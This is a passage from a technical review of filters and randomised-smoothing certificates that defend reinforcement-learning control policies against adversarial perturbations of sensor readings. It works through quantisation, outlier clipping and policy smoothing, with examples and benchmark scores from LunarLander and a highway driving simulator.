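A quantisation boundary at zero is a poor choice because zero is the target value in many control tasks. In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the landing pad is at position zero and an upright craft has angle zero. If a boundary lies at zero, the slightest perturbation to an upright craft's angle reading determines whether the policy receives a tilt to the left or to the right. An odd number of levels avoids this.

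A designer must also choose the range to divide, and the range that the simulator declares for each number can be too wide. For LunarLander's horizontal position, the declared range is −2.5 to 2.5, but the episode ends when the craft reaches −1 or 1, so only six of the sixteen levels would ever occur. The declared range for the angle is a full turn in either direction, and sixteen levels on it would make an upright craft appear tilted by 24 degrees. In version 2 of the task, which Mohan and colleagues used, the declared range for the angle was half as wide, and the false tilt would be 12 degrees. A filter that takes its range from the simulator can therefore become twice as coarse after a software update.

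Rounding also interferes with policies that estimate speed from successive positions. With a rounding step of 0.133, a craft that moves 0.02 per time step seems to stand still for five or six time steps and then jump by 0.133.

### Rounding in training as well

When the policy trains behind the same rounding, both T₁ and T₂ round, and the rounding error no longer counts as a disturbance because the policy has learned to act on the coarse values. The attacker can then cause an error only by pushing a reading across a rounding boundary. If the true value is more than ε away from every boundary, the error is zero. If it is closer to one and ε is less than D, the error can be a full step, D.

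Rounding appears to make the bound worse, because the bound uses the worst state and rounding raises the worst error from ε to D. With 4 bits and a perturbation budget ε of 0.05, D is 0.133. The case for rounding therefore depends on how often a state is close enough to a rounding boundary for the perturbation to push it across.

The attacker can flip a reading to the next level if it lies within ε of a boundary. If readings are spread evenly over the range, the share that lies this close is 2ε/D. The table applies this formula to the four non-zero budgets in the benchmark of Mohan and colleagues, with 4 bits and a range from −1 to 1. The last column assumes eight independent features.

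| Budget ε | Share of readings that can be flipped | Share of observations with at least one such reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7.5% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 73% |
| 0.025 | 37.5% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 75% | over 99.9% |

At a budget of 0.067, half the step, the attacker can flip every reading. The last column is only a rough guide, since position, speed and angle are not independent in a real flight. The two leg contacts are also easier to protect than the six continuous features, and leaving them out lowers the figure for a budget of 0.01 from 73% to 62%. At all but the smallest budget, most observations still contain at least one vulnerable number.

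Rounding does not reduce the average error either. Suppose the attacker wants to push a reading upwards. This works only if the reading lies within ε below a boundary, which happens with probability ε/D, and it then raises the reading by D. The average shift is

(ε/D) · D = ε,

exactly as much as without a filter, whatever the step. Rounding replaces a small error at every step with a large error at a few. For a policy that responds in proportion to its input, such as the lane-keeping policy, that is no improvement. It can be one for a neural policy so steep that an error of ε already does nearly as much damage as an error of D, because the attacker then has influence on fewer steps.

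A craft that descends steadily crosses every boundary on its way, which gives an attacker a brief opportunity at each one. If the reading changes by 0.02 per step and the budget is 0.01, the attacker can shift the change of level by at most half a step in either direction. A craft that hovers near a boundary is in more danger, because the attacker can choose between two levels at every step while the craft stays there.

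A coarser grid reduces the number of flips but makes each one larger and removes more information. Luu and colleagues chose the step size for each of five simulated robots by trying several values. The table compares each step size with the attacker's budget, and the last column gives the largest shift that an attack can cause in a single rounded number.

| Robot | Step D | Budget ε | Largest shift after rounding |
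|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Hopper | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Walker2d | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reacher | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

In every row, the budget is at least half the step, so an attacker who knows the grid can change the rounded value of any reading. An attacker who ignores the grid does less well on Hopper and Walker2d, where a full-sized push in an arbitrary direction crosses a boundary only half the time. On Ant and the pendulum, such a push always crosses several boundaries, and the rounded reading shifts by the full budget. The arithmetic therefore gives little reason to expect protection on those two robots, although Luu and colleagues measured some improvement on all five.

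### When rounding does remove the attack

Rounding works perfectly if the true values form groups too far apart for the attacker to make a value round to the wrong group. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) calls such data separable. The paper found about four million distinct pixel colours in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, with no clear gaps between them.

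Quantisation is ideal for a leg-contact sensor, whose true value is always 0 or 1. Rounding to the nearer of the two removes every perturbation smaller than 0.5. It leaves clean readings unchanged, so it does not affect performance on them, even if the policy was trained without rounding. Gear positions and on-off switches are also discrete, but heights, speeds and angles vary continuously. A designer could therefore round only the discrete readings, instead of applying the same number of bits to the whole observation.

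The size of the perturbation relative to the step also explains why rounding inside a network can fail where rounding its input succeeds. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) studied image classifiers that round the values passed from layer to layer. A perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, and once it is large enough, rounding increases it further. Using fewer bits made this amplification worse. The paper describes rounding the input image as an effective defence, because the perturbation is still small there. For a control policy, the step should be compared with the perturbation to the sensor reading. In a low-dimensional observation, the attack budget is often a large fraction of any step the policy can tolerate.

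### Limits set by recent readings

For outlier clipping, let m be the median of the last w readings before the current one, and let S be their median absolute deviation, which is the median of the distances |oᵢ − m|. The filter's output is

- o(t), if it lies between m − kS and m + kS
- the nearer of these two limits, if it does not.

Mohan and colleagues set k = 4. For Gaussian data, the median absolute deviation is about 0.67 standard deviations, so the limits lie about 2.7 standard deviations from the median. With a long window and no attack, about 0.7% of Gaussian readings fall outside these limits. In an observation of eight independent numbers, the filter would alter at least one number about 5% of the time.

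The median absolute deviation is used here because outliers hardly affect it. Like the median, it resists corruption of almost half the values. In an example from *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017), one wrong value raises the standard deviation of a small data set from 0.035 to 25.41. Clipping limits based on the larger figure would let almost any value through, including the outlier itself.

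Mohan and colleagues give the limits in standard deviations in their library's documentation, but in median absolute deviations in their paper. The difference matters because if a filter computed the mean and standard deviation from five readings including the current one, no reading could be more than two standard deviations from the mean, however extreme. A limit of four standard deviations would never take effect. The window would need at least 18 readings before a single outlier could exceed that limit.

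### What gets past the limits

Clipping does not reduce a perturbation that keeps the reading inside the limits. Suppose the last five heights of a descending craft were 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and it is now at 5. The median is 8 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so limits set four deviations either side of the median are 4 and 12. The true height passes unchanged, without the lag of an average or a median. But the steady descent increases the deviation and so widens the limits, which lets an attacker lower the reading by 1 or raise it by 7 without it being clipped.

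If the attacker reports a height of a million, clipping reduces it to 12, which is still 7 too high. The related Hampel filter, described in *A Novel Approach to Speed Up Hampel Filter for Outlier Detection*, replaces an outlier with the median instead of the limit. Here it would return 8, an error of 3. The standard version centres its window on the reading it checks, so a controller would have to use past readings only.

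Persistent corruption shifts the limits that a filter computes from recent readings. If a craft is perfectly still and an attacker starts adding 0.05 to every reading, a filter with a five-reading window suppresses the error for three steps. By then, three of the five stored readings contain the offset, so the median has moved to the false value and the filter lets the error through. A slowly growing error also shifts the median. On a noisy sensor it may never exceed the limits, because the error changes little between readings and the limits move with it.

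An attacker can also aim at the limits themselves. A change of up to ε in each stored reading can move the median by ε and the median absolute deviation by 2ε, so with k = 4 a limit can move by up to

ε + 4 · 2ε = 9ε.

For example, suppose the stored readings are −1.5, −1.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 3.5, and the current reading is 10. The upper limit is 8.5, so the filter outputs 8.5. If the attacker moves each stored reading by 0.5, to −1, −1, 0, 3 and 3, the limit and the output both drop to 4, a change nine times as large as the attacker's. This only works when the true reading is near or beyond a limit, as during a sharp manoeuvre. The value-loss bound does not directly cover such effects, because it treats the filter as a function of the current observation, and these limits depend on earlier ones.

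### True readings that look abnormal

The filter's false alarms are a more immediate problem because they occur even without an attacker. When a machine has barely moved for a while, the limits are narrow, so the first readings of a real movement fall outside them.

Suppose a sensor measures how far an object has fallen. The object is at rest, then falls freely, and its total distance fallen at successive time steps is 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 units. With a window of five readings and k = 4, the two versions of the filter give the following outputs.

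| Steps since release | True distance | Clipped to the limit | Replaced by the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 4 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

For three steps, the policy receives no sign that the object is moving. Clipping then lets part of the movement through, whereas replacing outliers with the median holds the output back longer, after which it jumps from 4 to 36. Sensor noise would widen the limits a little and soften the effect, so the filter does the most harm to readings from sensors with little noise, which are normally the most precise ones.

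Clipping distorts switch readings even more. Before landing, a leg-contact reading is 0 at every step, so its median and median absolute deviation are both 0 and the clipping limits allow only 0. When the leg touches the ground, the filter changes the 1 back to 0 for (w + 1)/2 steps, where w is the number of readings in an odd window. The delay is three steps for a window of 5 and 11 steps for a window of 21. During that time, a policy that should cut the engine on contact may keep firing it.

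These delays assume that the filter stores the raw readings. If it stores its own outputs instead, it clips every 1 to 0 before adding it to the window. The window then contains only zeros, so the limits stay at 0 for the rest of the flight and the policy never receives the contact reading. Storing the outputs keeps large false values out of the window, but it also prevents the filter from adapting to a change in the true value.

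The usual remedy for a zero deviation is to set a minimum width for the limits. For the contact sensor, the width would have to be at least 1 to let the true change through, and the filter would then do nothing. For a height or a speed, the minimum must allow for the largest true change in one step. If that change exceeds the attack budget, as it often will for a fast machine, an attack within the budget can pass even when the machine is still. A filter that examines one number at a time cannot always distinguish a manoeuvre from an attack. The engine command could help distinguish them, but the filter does not receive it.

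Mohan and colleagues found that outlier clipping did far more harm than the attacks did in LunarLander, a task with two contact switches and frequent engine firings. Their scores do not show which of these features caused the harm.

### Limits set by physics

The false alarms disappear if the limits are fixed and wide enough to contain every value the machine can really produce. The filter then raises any reading below the lower limit to that limit, reduces any reading above the upper limit to that limit, and leaves the rest unchanged. It uses only the current reading, so it adds no lag, and it does not alter true readings.

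Clipping also never makes an attack worse. If the true value lies inside the range, clipping moves a false value outside the range closer to it and leaves a false value inside the range unchanged. A designer can therefore add this filter after training at almost no risk, provided the limits are correct.

The benefit is equally limited. The declared range for LunarLander's horizontal position is −2.5 to 2.5, but the craft stays between −1 and 1 until the episode ends. A perturbation of up to 0.05 therefore cannot push the reading out of range, and the filter leaves it unchanged. For a contact sensor that reads 0, the filter removes a perturbation of −0.05 but not one of +0.05. Fixed clipping mainly helps against sparse corruption of unlimited size, where it turns a false position of a million into 2.5. Tighter limits of −1 and 1 would still contain every position at which the policy has to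 act.

A clipping filter is harmless only if its limits and its output are in the units the policy trained on. The library by Mohan and colleagues includes a filter called NormalizeClip, which uses the simulator's bounds to map observations to the range from −1 to 1, though their results table has no scores for it. If the policy trained on raw readings, the rescaled observations would be wrong even without an attack. For example, a speed of 5 on a declared range of −10 to 10 would become 0.5. Clipping the raw speed at 1 would also be wrong, because the 5 would become 1.

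## Proven guarantees from adding random noise to observations

A related defence, randomised smoothing, comes with a guaranteed minimum score under attack, unlike the filters described so far. The defender adds fresh random noise to every observation before the policy uses it. The policy's average behaviour over this noise changes gradually with the observation, even where the policy itself changes abruptly. "Smoothing" refers to this gradual change, not to averaging over time.

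Suppose a policy fires the left engine when the craft's angle reads below zero and the right engine otherwise. If the true angle is −0.01, an attacker who adds 0.02 to the reading always makes the policy fire the right engine instead of the left. If the defender adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the policy fires the left engine 54% of the time without the attack and 46% of the time with it. The attack now changes that rate by only 8 percentage points, but the policy fires the wrong engine 46% of the time even when nobody attacks.

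### An attacker who reacts to the noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the standard proof for image classifiers in 2019. Adding Gaussian noise to an image produces a Gaussian distribution centred on that image, and an attack moves the centre without changing the width. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the distributions with and without the attack overlap heavily, so the attack cannot change the probability of any output by much.

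This classifier proof extends to a whole episode, with all its observations treated as one very long image, if the attacker chooses every perturbation in advance. But Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker can watch the machine's actions, which reveal something about the noise. For example, an attacker could raise the second reading if the noise in the first was positive and lower it otherwise. The two noisy readings together then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian, so the proof fails.

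Another approach is to certify each action separately, by proving that no permitted perturbation changes it. This guarantees the total reward only if the proof succeeds at every step, because after a single failure the machine may enter states that nobody has checked. But many actions have little effect on the reward, such as those in Pong while the ball is moving away from the paddle. Kumar and colleagues therefore certify the total reward directly and allow individual actions to change.

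### Policy smoothing and its bound

In their method, policy smoothing, the policy receives the attacked observation plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every number. The attacker has one budget B for the whole episode, which limits the Euclidean length of all the perturbations δ₁, δ₂, … together:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

The attacker can spread this budget evenly or save it for critical moments.

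The proof builds on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Among all outcomes that have at least a given probability without an attack, the lemma identifies the one that a given attack makes least likely. When the noisy observation follows a Gaussian of the same width with and without the attack, this outcome occurs when the noise in the direction of the attack is below some threshold.

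Kumar and colleagues extend the lemma to attackers who react. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by choosing at random, because some deterministic strategy does at least as much damage. They then work backwards from the end of the episode. The events up to a given step determine the attacker's remaining budget. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the worst case depends only on the length of the remaining perturbation and doesn't change if all of it is moved into the current step. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget into the first number of the first observation, when the attacker has nothing to react to yet.

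The result is a simple formula. If the total reward reaches some threshold with probability at least p when there is noise but no attack, then under any attack within the budget it does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For p = 0.95 and B = σ, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and subtracting 1 gives 0.645. The guaranteed probability is Φ(0.645), or about 0.74.

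| Success without attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The formula holds for every reward threshold, so it also bounds the average reward. In Cartpole, a cart balances a pole and earns one point per step for up to 200 steps. If a policy lasts the full 200 steps 95% of the time, its average reward is guaranteed to be at least 0.74 × 200 = 148 points when B = σ.

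The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions about the task. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the policy earns the reward only if the first noisy number is below a threshold. An attacker who shifts that number by B reduces the success rate to exactly the bound. Real tasks are usually less fragile, so the guarantee can be far below a policy's actual performance.

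The defender must also estimate p by running the noisy policy. Even if all 10,000 test episodes succeed, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.9997. With that bound, the guaranteed success rate falls below one half once B exceeds about 3.4σ.

### Small noise certifies almost nothing

Most attacks in this literature have a budget for each step. If every perturbation has Euclidean length ε, the combined perturbation over an episode of H steps has length B = ε√H.

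If an attacker moves each of the eight numbers in a LunarLander observation by 0.05, the largest budget in the benchmark of Mohan and colleagues, the perturbation has a length of 0.05 × √8 = 0.14. This is 14σ for a single step if the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.01. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time without an attack then has a guaranteed success rate of about 4 × 10⁻³⁶. Over a flight of 400 steps, the length of the combined perturbation is 283σ.

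For σ to equal B on that flight, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of 2.8. The horizontal position only ranges from −1 to 1 before the episode ends, so the sensor readings would give the policy almost no information. Adding a little noise may still help against particular attacks, and Mohan and colleagues test it as one of their filters, but the theorem doesn't show that it helps at such budgets.

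### Results on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on Cartpole, Mountain Car and the Atari games Pong and Freeway, adding noise during both training and operation. They shortened Pong to a single point, which takes about 100 steps, and Freeway to 250 steps. They tested noise levels as high as 0.6 and 0.8 on Cartpole. They computed each certificate from 10,000 episodes.

In Cartpole and one-point Pong, the guaranteed reward of the smoothed policies under any attack was higher than the measured reward of ordinary policies under one practical attack. The certificates were therefore large enough to be useful on these tasks. The practical attack was strong because it saved its budget for steps where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward.

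The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side scores 21 points. The formula has to cover tasks in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, but in Pong each point is nearly independent of the ones before it. To lower the average over many points, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of points. The defender would have to increase the noise at the same rate to keep the guarantee, but the policy doesn't tolerate more noise in a longer game. A robot that repeats a short task all day would have the same problem, unless its operator certified each repetition separately.

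Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed policies using knowledge of the noise distribution, choosing each perturbation by averaging over 128 random draws. The policies did much better than their certificates guaranteed. The certificates may understate the policies' robustness, or the attack may have been weak because the attacker could not know which noise the policy would receive next.

### Guarantees for single actions

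In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) developed certificates for individual actions at about the same time. Their method applies to policies that estimate the future reward of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. It averages these estimates over many noisy copies of the observation, then calculates a certified radius. A perturbation whose length is below this radius cannot change the chosen action.

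The radius depends on the range of values that the network's estimates can take, which the designer has to guess from sampled episodes. In an example from *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024), the best two actions have estimates of 3 and −3 and the noise is 0.1. The radius is 0.086 if the range is −3.5 to 3.5, but only 0.007 if it is −10 to 10. If the guessed range is too narrow, the certified radius is therefore too large.

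They replace the average with a vote, in which each noisy copy counts for the action it favours. If the top two actions receive shares q₁ and q₂ of the votes, the radius is

(σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

With 100 copies, the allowance for sampling error is 0.12, so even a unanimous vote counts as only 0.88 against 0.12. The largest radius is then about 1.16σ, or 0.116 for noise of 0.1. Spread evenly over an image of 84 by 84 pixels, this is a change of 0.0014 per pixel, about a third of one grey level. The attacks in the same paper change each pixel by up to 0.05, about 36 times as much. Any resistance to those attacks is therefore an experimental finding that the certificate does not guarantee.

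Wu and colleagues also proved bounds for whole episodes. One has the same form as the formula above, with B = ε√H. To compute another, which applies only to deterministic tasks, they list the actions an attacker could cause at each step, follow every resulting course of the game, and take the lowest total reward. This bound can be tighter, but the number of courses to follow grows rapidly with the attack budget.

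### The cost in clean performance

More noise permits a larger attack budget for the same p, but it also lowers p. How much noise a policy tolerates depends heavily on the task. Wu and colleagues found noise levels of 0.01 to 0.03 suitable for almost all their Pong policies, but could use levels up to 1.0 on Freeway. The extra noise on Freeway improved the certificates only for policies that had been trained for robustness.

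Sun, Gao and Weng measured how much performance is lost by adding noise and tried to reduce the loss. For policies that choose among discrete actions, they trained a second network to remove the noise before the policy acts. For simulated walking and hopping robots, they trained the policy with noise and used the median of its actions over many noisy copies of the current observation. The median adds no lag because it doesn't use past observations. The table gives normalised scores, averaged over three Atari games or two robots. The last column is the lowest score under the attacks tested, which could change each pixel by up to 0.05 in the games and each number in the observation by up to 0.075 for the robots.

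| Policy | No attack | Lowest score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, no noise | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Atari, noise added after training | 0.424 | 0.000 |
| Atari, noise and trained denoiser | 0.989 | 0.377 |
| Robots, no noise | 0.870 | 0.132 |
| Robots, noise added after training | 0.783 | 0.138 |
| Robots, noise in training as well | 0.929 | 0.226 |

Noise added after training cut the Atari policies' scores by more than half and gave them no protection. The paper presents this as a failure of earlier smoothing methods, including policy smoothing, which it describes as applying noise only at test time. This criticism is unfair to Kumar and colleagues, who trained their policies with noise. The comparison does show how much noise harms the performance of a policy trained without it.

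The denoiser restored nearly all the clean performance at noise levels of 0.1 on Pong and Freeway and 0.05 on RoadRunner. Its protection depended on what the attacker knew. On RoadRunner, the smoothed policy scored 47,480 without an attack, 17,740 under ordinary projected gradient descent, and zero when the attacker accounted for the noise and the denoiser when computing the perturbation.

Designers can also train a policy to have a larger certified radius. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) derives a differentiable substitute for this radius that training can optimise directly.

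### Certificates for risk-averse returns

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify the exponential utility of the total reward R,

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where E denotes the average over episodes and β is negative for a risk-averse user. For small β, this is roughly the average reward plus β/2 times its variance, so variable rewards count for less. At β = −1, a policy that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has a utility of 0.38, compared with an average reward of 0.5.

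Their method considers every distribution of episodes within a set statistical distance of the unattacked one, which includes every distribution the attacker can cause. Finding the worst of these reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns, which a standard solver can handle. To calculate the distance, they assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. The lemma by Kumar and colleagues partly supports this assumption for Euclidean budgets, because it proves that later perturbations cannot make the worst case worse.

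Li and colleagues tested the method on LunarLander with noise of 0.05 and on CartPole with noise of 0.2. Policies trained to be risk-averse generally had higher certified rewards than those trained to maximise average reward, even when the certificate was for average reward. On LunarLander, the certificates improved as β in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then worsened at −0.8, where the policy had become too cautious. A simpler machine-repair task suggests why moderate caution helps. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so a false reading of its wear is less likely to change the decision.

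### Why the proofs do not cover the other filters

These proofs do not carry over to averages or medians over time, rounding or clipping, because they depend on the overlap between the noisy observations with and without an attack. A fixed filter adds no randomness, so σ is zero, B/σ is infinite and the guaranteed probability is zero. If an attack changes the filter's output at all, a policy could succeed with the old output and fail with the new one. Any guarantee then needs assumptions about the policy, such as the smoothness that Luu and colleagues assume. The median's guarantee when only a minority of readings are corrupt applies to the filtered reading, not directly to the reward.

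A designer can still combine a filter with noise. The theorem by Kumar and colleagues treats everything after the noise as part of the policy, so it still holds if a moving average or a rounding step comes next. On a constant signal, a 3-step average would reduce the standard deviation of the added noise from σ to 0.58σ, which might raise p and therefore the guaranteed reward. But the lag it adds could lower p, so the designer would have to measure p again with the filter in place.

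## Side-by-side benchmarks of filters added after training

The calculations so far predict how a filter changes a reading, but not how much that change affects a particular policy's performance. Mohan and colleagues measured this in the RoAd-RL benchmark, published in June 2026, by adding each of the four filters in turn to the same trained policies. Averaging gave the most protection in their hardest LunarLander test. But it also cut a simulated car's return (its total reward per episode) by nearly half when the attacks were doing no harm.

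### The design of RoAd-RL

Mohan and colleagues trained six policies, using three algorithms on each of two tasks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future reward of every available action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions in small steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC) produces continuous commands, such as a throttle setting.

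LunarLander's observation has eight numbers. DQN and PPO switch the engines on and off, while SAC sets the throttle. The second task uses highway-env, a traffic simulator that rewards a car for driving fast, keeping to the rightmost lanes and avoiding collisions. Its observation has 25 numbers. In the default format described in highway-env's *Observations*, these are five values for each of five vehicles: a flag for whether the vehicle exists, two coordinates and two velocities. DQN and PPO choose from a short list of commands, such as changing to the left lane or going faster, and the simulator's controllers do the steering. SAC steers and accelerates directly.

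The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the saliency attack, with budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. At each budget, Mohan and colleagues ran 40 episodes with each of three random seeds, for a total of 600 episodes per combination of policy, attack and filter. Each filter had one setting: an average of 3 readings, a median of 5, rounding to 4 bits, or clipping at 4 median absolute deviations.

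The score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the same area for the policy with neither attack nor filter. A score of 1 means no loss, and a score below 0 means a negative average return. If straight lines join the five measured points, the returns at the smallest to largest budgets have weights of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%. A policy with returns of 280, 270, 240, 150 and 60 would score 0.59, although it loses almost four fifths of its return at the largest budget.

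Clean performance with the filter on therefore counts for only 5%. The benchmark also ran every filter without an attack, but the published table omits those results. Readers therefore have to estimate how much a filter reduces clean performance from cases in which the attack had little effect.

| Policy and attack | No filter | 3-step average | 5-step median | 4-bit rounding | Outlier clipping |
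|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander SAC, projected gradient descent | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.656 | 0.346 | −0.846 |
| LunarLander DQN, fast gradient | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.794 | 0.547 | −0.453 |
| LunarLander DQN, saliency | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.886 | 0.431 | −0.499 |
| Highway SAC, fast gradient | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.530 | 0.987 | 0.318 |
| Highway DQN, fast gradient | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.933 | 0.983 |

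### Averages and medians on the lander

The top row shows the best result for any filter. Projected gradient descent reduced the SAC lander's score by 41%. Averaging recovered about two fifths of that loss, and the median about a sixth. Mohan and colleagues report a 27% recovery from averaging because they measure the gain relative to the attacked score of 0.590.

Averaging helped little in the other five LunarLander tests with DQN or SAC. It added at most 0.035, and under the saliency attack on DQN it subtracted 0.035.

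Mohan and colleagues suggest that averaging helps by partly suppressing perturbations that are correlated over time. This explanation is doubtful, because averaging does not reduce a constant error.

A more likely reason, though the paper does not test it, is that the attack on SAC often reversed direction, and averaging would damp errors that alternate in this way. The continuous lander has abrupt switches that would encourage such reversals. According to Gymnasium, the main engine is off for any negative command and jumps to half power at zero, so near zero a small error in the observation can start or stop the engine.

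Filter lag did little harm on the lander task. Under the fast gradient attack, SAC scored 0.967 with no filter, 0.970 with the averaging filter and 0.968 with the median filter, so lag and attack together lowered the score by about 3%.

This is because the height reading changes little from one step to the next. LunarLander runs at 50 steps per second, and Gymnasium's scale factors imply that the height reading changes by 0.0225 times the vertical speed reading at each step. At a speed reading of 0.5, that is 0.011 per step, so the average is wrong by 0.011 and the median by 0.023, both less than half of the largest attack budget. The descending craft in the earlier examples moved by twice the attacker's budget at every step, which made it a much harder case for these filters than the real task.

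### Smoothing on the highway

The highway SAC policy is a clear counterexample to the claim in the RoAd-RL abstract that "temporal smoothing consistently achieves strong performance". Without a filter, the policy scored between 1.002 and 1.004 under all three attacks, so the attacks had done no damage for a filter to undo. With temporal smoothing, its score fell to between 0.530 and 0.547.

Across all 18 pairings of policy and attack, averaging raised the score in six, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in three. Only one of the six gains exceeded 0.04. In the body of the paper, Mohan and colleagues make the narrower claim that averaging is the most reliable defence on LunarLander, which their table supports better. They also note that the highway SAC policy performs worse when filters distort its observations, but their examples are outlier clipping and a detector, not averaging.

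The table below gives the closest available figures for how much the filters reduce performance when sensor readings are unperturbed. The LunarLander figures come from the attack that harmed SAC least, and the highway figures are means over all three attacks.

| Filter | LunarLander SAC, fast gradient | Highway SAC, mean of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.967 | 1.003 |
| 3-step average | 0.970 | 0.539 |
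| 5-step median | 0.968 | 0.542 |
| 4-bit rounding | 0.387 | 0.983 |
| Outlier clipping | −0.862 | 0.311 |

Averaging and median filters barely reduced the return on the lander task but cut it by nearly half on the highway task. Rounding reduced the return much more on the lander task than on the highway task. Testing a filter on only one of these tasks would therefore have been misleading about its effect on the other.

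Mohan and colleagues attribute the highway loss to distorted observations but don't explain it further. Lag is probably the cause, because this policy steers the car itself and overcorrects when its reading of the car's position is late. Averaging barely changed the DQN car's score, which was 0.964 with it and 0.969 without. The simulator's controllers steer that car using its true position, so lag affects only the choice of manoeuvre.

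The median and the average scored almost the same, even though the median lags twice as far on a steadily changing signal, which suggests that lag is not the whole explanation. The observation format may also matter. By default, highway-env sorts the other vehicles, nearest first in its printed example, so a row can describe different cars at successive steps.

Suppose a row describes a car 12 metres ahead in the lane to the left for two steps, and then one 9 metres ahead in the lane to the right. With lanes four metres wide, the sideways offsets are −4, −4 and +4. The 3-step average reports a car 11 metres ahead and 1.3 metres to the left, partly in the policy's own lane, where there is no car. The median would usually report one of the real cars, but with a longer lag. Phantom cars created by averaging may therefore have offset the benefit of its shorter lag. The published scores do not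 show whether this happened, but running both filters on only the row for the controlled car would help to separate the two effects.

Two other studies show that late readings or actions can do serious damage. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, attacked driving policies in the CARLA simulator without adding noise, by replacing either the camera image or the numerical readings with an earlier version at chosen moments. A PPO policy collided more than twice as often as under the strongest rival attack they tested. Their attack is harsher than a filter's lag because the delays come at chosen moments and make the sensor readings inconsistent with each other, whereas a filter applied to the whole observation delays every number by a similar amount.

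Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) delayed the actions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by one or two steps in *RobustRLlib*, a benchmark of methods for training robust policies. The delay reduced the score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. In a feedback loop, a late observation has much the same effect as a late action.

One Hopper step lasts 8 milliseconds, so this delay was shorter than the median filter's 40-millisecond delay on LunarLander, which did almost no damage. The damage depends on how far the machine moves, and how badly it can go wrong, before the next correct reading arrives, so neither the number of steps nor the time in seconds is enough to predict it.

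### Rounding on both tasks

On LunarLander, rounding lowered the score in every test with DQN or SAC, by 0.24 to 0.58. The size of the drop depended little on the strength of the attack. The fast gradient attack alone lowered SAC's score by only 3%, but with rounding added the score fell by 61%, so most of that loss must come from the rounding.

Mohan and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They suggest that quantisation error distorts short lists of numbers more than the attack does, and that the method may suit images better. List length cannot fully explain the result, however, because the highway observation is also a short list and rounding lowered SAC's performance there by less than 3%.

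The effect of quantisation depends on how coarse the levels are compared with the precision the task requires. In version 2 of LunarLander, which the benchmark used, the declared range for speed was −5 to 5. Sixteen levels over that range are 0.67 apart, and the two nearest to zero are −0.33 and 0.33. Craft sinking at 0.05 and 0.6 would both appear to sink at 0.33, although the first is nearly hovering and the second may be about to crash. The policy trained with exact speeds and has never had to land using rounded ones.

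This calculation assumes the filter takes its range from the simulator, because the paper gives the number of bits but not the range they divide. A narrower range would have made the rounding on the highway much finer, so the small highway loss is weak evidence that coarse readings are enough for driving. A useful follow-up would report the step size in metres and metres per second, and reduce the number of bits until the return began to fall.

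### Outlier clipping and the frozen observation

Clipping was the worst of the four filters on LunarLander. With clipping, the DQN lander scored −0.453, −0.467 and −0.499 under the three attacks, and the SAC lander scored −0.862, −0.846 and −0.851. If the attacks were causing most of the loss, the scores would be lower under stronger attacks. They hardly change with the attack, so clipping itself must be causing most of the loss.

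The best average returns in training were 273 for DQN and 286 for SAC, where 200 counts as solving the task. If the clean returns in the evaluation were similar, the scores with clipping correspond to returns of roughly −125 for DQN and −245 for SAC. Chen and colleagues measured −214 for a policy that issues random commands in the continuous version of the task, so the trained SAC policy probably flew no better than chance with the filter on.

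Mohan and colleagues attribute this to distortions from filters that store past observations, and consider continuous control especially sensitive to them. The false alarms described earlier suggest, more specifically, that the filter hides the start of any real rotation or acceleration, so the policy keeps firing an engine whose effect does not show in the filtered readings.

Delayed contact readings from the legs add to the problem, but they alone are unlikely to explain such low returns, because a well-flown craft earns the reward for approaching the pad slowly and upright before a leg touches the ground.

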